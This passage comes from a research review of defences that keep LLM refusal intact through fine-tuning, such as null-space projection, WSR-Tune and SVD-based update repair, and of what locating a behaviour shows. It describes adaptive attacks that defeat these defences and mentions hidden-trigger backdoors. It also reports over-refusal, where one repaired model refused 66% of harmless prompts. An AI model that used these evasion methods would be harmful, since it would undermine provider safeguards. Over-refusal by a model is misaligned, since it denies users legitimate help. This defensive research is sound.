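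In these tests, the attacker could upload any data but could not change the training program, and did not choose data to get around the projection. The paper also tests "adaptive jailbreak" attacks, but these are prompts adapted to a finished model, so they don't test an attacker who adapts during fine-tuning. SPF still gives a provider useful protection against them. After fine-tuning on code, the strongest of these attacks succeeded against Llama in 17.6% of cases with SPF and in every case without it.

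### Keeping the response to harmful requests fixed

A defender can also choose the blocked directions using the hidden states that harmful requests produce. Let h be such a state at the input of a weight matrix. If fine-tuning changes the matrix by Δ and Δh = 0, the matrix's output for h does not change. The defender can collect many of these states, let P be the projection onto the directions they span, and allow only updates of the form Δ(I − P). These null-space updates do not change the matrix's output for any of the collected states.

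If every trained matrix follows this rule, the lowest layer gives its old output for a collected request, so the next layer receives its old input, and so on to the top. Fine-tuning, however long it lasts, therefore does not change the model's output for a request whose hidden states lie entirely in the protected directions. The rule would also stop the random rank-one attacks on such a request, because BAᵀ(I − P)h is zero for any B.

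Choosing how many directions to protect is difficult. If too few are protected, new harmful requests fall partly outside them, but protecting too many prevents the model from learning ordinary tasks, because harmless requests use many of the same directions. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the hidden states for two sets of harmful requests were not always more similar to each other than to those for maths questions.

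*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) reports that this compromise can work. Its method, GuardSpace, combines a null-space projection with a LoRA update that starts from directions unimportant for safety. With both parts, the harmful score was 3.6% and task accuracy was 28.0%. Without the projection, the harmful score rose to 52.0%, while accuracy barely changed, at 28.6%. Without the special starting point, the harmful score was only 5.2%, so most of the protection came from the projection. The paper also reports that directions learned from a few hundred prompts protected the model well across different task datasets. The comparison removes parts of the defence but keeps the attack the same, so it does not test an attacker who adapts to the projection.

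Kim and colleagues combine hidden-state directions with ordinary freezing. Their method, WSR-Tune, first finds the main directions U of the hidden states from harmful requests and refusals. It then rewrites each weight matrix W as

W̃ = WU

Each entry of W̃ determines how one output responds to one of the new directions, rather than to one number in the hidden state. WSR-Tune freezes the 10% of these entries with the largest gradients on refusals and trains the rest. Freezing every entry for a direction would block that direction completely, as a null-space projection does.

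In the safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, freezing half of the ordinary weights had left an average attack score of 18.43. Freezing 10% of the new entries brought it down to 14.67. The advantage was smaller in Llama-2-7B-Chat, again after fine-tuning on school mathematics:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important ordinary weights frozen | 9.2% | 40.4% |
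| Important new entries frozen | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Here, ordinary freezing achieved 84% of the improvement. Among newer models, WSR-Tune lowered the rate from 9.3% to 5.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.6% to 2.7% in Qwen2.5-7B, where fine-tuning had done little damage.

Surprisingly, the number of frozen entries had little effect on the attack success rate. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate was 6.8% with 1% of entries frozen and 5.6% with 20% frozen. The new directions may concentrate refusal in a tiny part of the model. But the team also chose a separate learning rate for each method, and smaller training steps can protect refusal by themselves. Training in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would help separate these explanations, but the published comparison of freeze sizes starts at 1%.

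Kim and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmless examples from ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, medical questions and school science. The attackers in their tests wrote jailbreak prompts for the finished models and had no influence on the training. The results therefore support WSR-Tune as protection against accidental loss of safety, but they don't show how many harmful examples it could withstand or how well it would resist an adaptive attacker.

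### Repairing the update after training

A defender who has both the original and the fine-tuned weights can calculate the update by subtraction, even without control of the training or access to its data. Lee and colleagues tested whether removing the largest directions of a harmful update would restore refusal.

Singular value decomposition writes the update to a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

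Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part adds a multiple of one output direction uᵢ when the hidden state points along one input direction vᵢ. The singular values σᵢ give the sizes of the parts, from largest to smallest. The repair deletes the two largest parts. If the sizes were 5, 3, 1 and 1, the repair would remove 34/36, or 94%, of the update's squared size.

The repair restored refusal in four models after short harmful fine-tuning that changed only their attention matrices. It takes its directions from the update itself, so it doesn't require a list of safety-critical directions, but it also can't separate harmful learning from useful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of harmful and maths updates overlap, so the repair would probably remove some of what a customer wanted the model to learn.

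On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary changes to the training weakened the repair. Lee and colleagues also built a detector that examines an update's singular values, and calibrated it on harmless fine-tuning of the same model. The detector missed most cases in which the repair failed, so a defender could easily trust a model that was still unsafe. An attacker who knew about the repair defeated it.

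## What locating a behaviour does and does not show

A defender who freezes or repairs part of a model assumes that safety is located there. "Safety is located here" can mean three different things:

1. Removing the part ends refusal.
2. Restoring the part's original state in a damaged model brings refusal back.
3. No change elsewhere can end refusal while the part keeps its original state.

Unplugging a lamp turns it off and plugging it back in turns it on again, so the first two claims are true of the plug. The third is false, because someone can still turn the lamp off by unscrewing the bulb, even if the plug is guarded.

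### The evidence each claim needs

Each claim concerns a different combination of original and changed parts:

| | Rest of the model original | Rest of the model changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Part original** | Aligned model | Restoration and freezing |
| **Part changed** | Removal | Ordinary harmful fine-tuning |

To support the removal claim, researchers have to show that the model still works in other respects and that removing the same amount elsewhere leaves refusal intact. Wei and colleagues largely met the first condition when they deleted under 3% of Llama 2's weights.

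To support the restoration claim, researchers have to put the original state into a damaged model and check that refusal returns because of that state's content, rather than because inserting anything foreign disturbs the model. Lee and colleagues did both in their patching experiments.

Restoration and freezing are easy to confuse because they share a cell in the table. A restoration test covers only the change that an earlier attack made to the rest of the model, whereas the third claim covers every possible change. No number of experiments can prove that claim, and one successful attack refutes it. Researchers can test the limited version that a provider needs, which is that a given kind and amount of training doesn't end refusal while the part is frozen.

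A failed freeze is such a successful attack, so it refutes the third claim. It does not refute the other two, because they describe other models. Training ended Llama's refusals even with layers 0 to 17 frozen, but this does not change the finding that restoring layer 18 repaired the model attacked without a freeze.

The third claim also becomes easier to satisfy as the part grows, and it is trivially true of the whole model. Freezing 39 of 40 layers preserved refusal in OLMo-2-13B, but this barely narrows down where refusal is located.

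### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar gap in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, which tested the common assumption that the best place to change a single fact in a language model is where the model stores it.

To locate a fact they used causal tracing. They fed the model a prompt such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and added noise to the part that names the university, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they copied in hidden states from a run without noise and measured

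tracing effect = p(true answer, with restored states) − p(true answer, without them)

This is a restoration test in which the damage comes from noise instead of fine-tuning. A large effect at a layer means that the states there carry the fact.

They then edited the same facts, for example so that the model would place the university in Sweden. The main editing method, ROME, makes a small change to one feed-forward layer. Across 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6 was −0.13. If the assumption were right, it would be clearly positive. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

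Part of that result may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the pattern held with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have built up. They think causal tracing answers a different question from which layer to edit, not that it is wrong. The distinction between locating a behaviour and choosing where to edit also applies to refusal, but their figures don't, because they tested only short factual prompts.

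*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports a similar result for truthfulness. An earlier method had singled out certain attention heads, which are parallel units inside a layer's attention part. The best interventions the researchers found at those heads steered the model about as well as full alignment training did. But interventions optimised at 16 randomly chosen heads worked nearly as well, so the success at the selected heads was not good evidence that truthfulness was located there. With the earlier, cruder intervention, the selected heads had looked very different from random ones. A location can therefore look special only because nobody has searched hard for a way to get the same effect elsewhere, and fine-tuning is a search of this kind.

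Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something, supports the same conclusion. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions of a model worked as well as changing the located ones. Nobody knows which weights hold a piece of knowledge in an ordinary model, so researchers can't tell whether the localization method found the wrong weights or whether finding the right ones doesn't help. *LACUNA* (2026) proposes a testbed that fixes the storage location before the model sees the data. A model built the same way for refusal would let researchers freeze the weights they know hold it.

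### Recovery with and without training

The effect of removing neurons can also be temporary. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained three small language models to label names of people, places and organisations. They then ranked each model's neurons by how distinctively they responded to place names, set the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

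In DistilBERT, the labelling score fell from 0.937 to 0.034 out of 1 after pruning, then recovered to 0.915 after retraining for two passes through the data. Before pruning, layer 6 had the largest share of the neurons that ranked high for place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, while layer 4's had risen from 14% to 20%. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" now also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

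The evidence for relocation is weaker than it looks, because the score ranks neurons against one another, so some layer always ranks highest. The selected neurons were also apparently not the ones DistilGPT2 needed most, since pruning them lowered its score from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning equally many at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. DistilBERT's collapse and quick recovery are more convincing, though its retraining data contained labelled place names and so taught the concept again. Retraining restored the behaviour through other weights after the original neurons were pruned, much as fine-tuning can remove a safety behaviour by changing other weights while the safety-critical ones stay frozen.

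Models can compensate for a missing part without any training, too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave factual prompts to a 7-billion-parameter language model. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, and measured how much each of the other layers contributed to the score of the model's preferred answer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the earlier one's output was replaced. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less.

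Suppose a layer adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later layer adds 2 more than usual when the first one is removed. Removing the first layer then lowers the score by only 1, so a removal test would underestimate that layer's contribution by two thirds.

This compensation has a different cause from the rerouting that defeats a freeze. In McGrath and colleagues' experiment, the weights never change. The later layer responds to a changed input within a single run, and the effect disappears when the missing output is restored. In harmful fine-tuning, many training steps change the free weights to fit data with different answers, and the changes stay. Compensation within a run tends to preserve the model's original answer, so it could make refusal harder to remove. It can't explain why a freeze fails, because freezing weights doesn't remove any output for later layers to compensate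 for.

It does complicate the removal claim. If refusal survives the removal of a layer, that layer may still have been contributing to it.

### A location that did help

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem lies with certain localization methods, not localization itself. Causal tracing and similar methods measure only how a component affects the model's output. Guo and colleagues think this favours components that turn a fact into an answer and misses those that retrieve the fact.

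To find the retrieval step directly, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states at each layer, using a set of athletes in three sports. The feed-forward layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest were presumably where the sport was retrieved. They then taught three models a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes by training only those layers. For comparison, they trained the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing or at random.

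To test whether the old facts were gone, they retrained each model on the correct sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Using probes, they could also still read the original sport from the early layers of the models edited by causal tracing, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%. Those edits had changed a later step and left the fact in place, so retraining could reconnect it.

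This is good evidence that some locations are better than others for making a change last. It comes from only one task, though, because in the others the old facts were either too easy or too hard to relearn under every method.

Refusal is more like the task that was too easy than the one that produced the 20% figure, where one athlete's sport reveals little about another's. In the easy task, the team changed the sport of every basketball player, and retraining on half of them taught the model to answer "basketball" for the rest. Similarly, a few harmful examples teach a model to comply with requests it has never seen. A model also needs no new information to stop refusing, whereas relearning a fact requires information that the edit removed.

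Refusal has no obvious equivalent of the lookup layers. The nearest is probably the place where a model recognises that a request is harmful. But Lee and colleagues' probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after the attack, so fine-tuning had mostly left that recognition intact and broken its link to refusing. Protecting the recognition would therefore protect something the attack did not target.

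*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports mixed results from a newer test on language models that carry out multi-step tasks under supervision. It compares LoRA training on an overseer's corrections with the same training restricted to layers selected by a causal analysis. On a Qwen model, the restricted version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It did slightly worse on the main measure (0.225 against 0.205, where lower is better) but preserved more of the model's existing abilities. Across five model families, the paper calls localized editing "neither miracle nor mirage". *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), on unlearning, treats localization as one input to choosing an intervention, not as the target itself. That seems the right way to use it in a defence too.

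### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues drew on their own failures to write five checks that a defence based on locating a behaviour should pass. Most of the examples come from Llama-3.1-8B, and several concern the repair that deletes the two largest directions of an update.

Testing a defence only against attackers who don't know about it can make it look stronger than it is. After short attacks on four models, the repair restored refusal to 76–100%. In an ordinary attack on Llama, the two largest directions held about 60% of the update's squared size. An attacker who knew about the repair spread the update almost evenly over 16 directions, so that the top two held only 15%, and the model still refused nothing after the repair. A second attacker who knew about the repair tried a different approach, and the repair still brought refusal back to 72–94% in the two runs where the attack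 had worked. The repair would have looked robust if the team had tried only this second approach, so one failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence is safe.

A report that a freeze works should state the range of conditions in which it held. Llama's freeze held at five harmful examples but had failed by 100. The limit can also depend on other factors, such as the length of training. When the team kept the same 100 examples and trained for longer, refusal after the repair fell from 85% in the shortest runs to 34% in the longest.

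Tests of a repaired model should include harmless prompts. One repair added the refusal direction back into the hidden states of a damaged Qwen model. The repaired model refused 98% of harmful requests, almost the same as the original model's 99%, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, while the original refused none.

**Beat a matched control.** Another repair, modelled on a published method called Safe LoRA, keeps only the part of an update that lies along the directions of the model's alignment training. This also makes the update much smaller. As a control, the team shrank the whole update by the same amount without changing its direction. Llama's refusal rates were:

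| Attack | Kept alignment directions | Shrank the whole update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all matrices in each layer | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Ordinary, attention matrices only | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Adaptive, spread over many directions | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Adaptive, second approach | 92–94% | 92–94% |

The choice of directions helped against ordinary attacks but made no difference against the adaptive ones.

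Locating the behaviour did not give the defender a usable signal. The team's detector, which measures how evenly an update is spread, flagged only three of the 14 failed repairs, all from the attacker who had spread the update. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, where the update looked no different from a harmless one.

### Which checks are necessary

A defence always needs a stated range of conditions in which it works, so that a provider knows when to rely on it. It also needs a test on harmless prompts, because without one the repaired Qwen model would have looked as good as the original.

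The adaptive attack is necessary only if someone may attack on purpose, as a customer of a public fine-tuning service might.

A matched control is needed to show that a defence works because of the location it targets, but not to show that it protects the model. In the table above, shrinking the update restored refusal against both adaptive attackers, so a provider who cared only about safety could use it. However, the shrunken updates kept only 8% to 17% of their size, so a customer would probably lose most of what the training had added.

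If a defence works only under some conditions, the provider needs a way to tell when it has failed. Whether freezing weights works depends on how much of the fine-tuning data is harmful, which a provider often doesn't know. The provider can check for failure without examining the weights, by putting harmful requests to each finished model and counting the refusals, although this would miss a model that misbehaves only when it sees a hidden trigger phrase.

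Passing all five checks would still not be enough, because none of them measures whether the customer's training worked. Freezing the entire model would preserve refusal against any number of harmful examples, even if attackers knew about the freeze, but the customer's training would have no effect. It is also hard to measure how much of the customer's improvement survives, because the result depends on the metric. In nine repairs of Llama models trained on mostly ordinary data, Lee and colleagues found that the repaired models kept 98% of the improvement on average when measured by the probability of the reference answers, but only 28% when measured by how closely the wording of the models' own answers matched those references.
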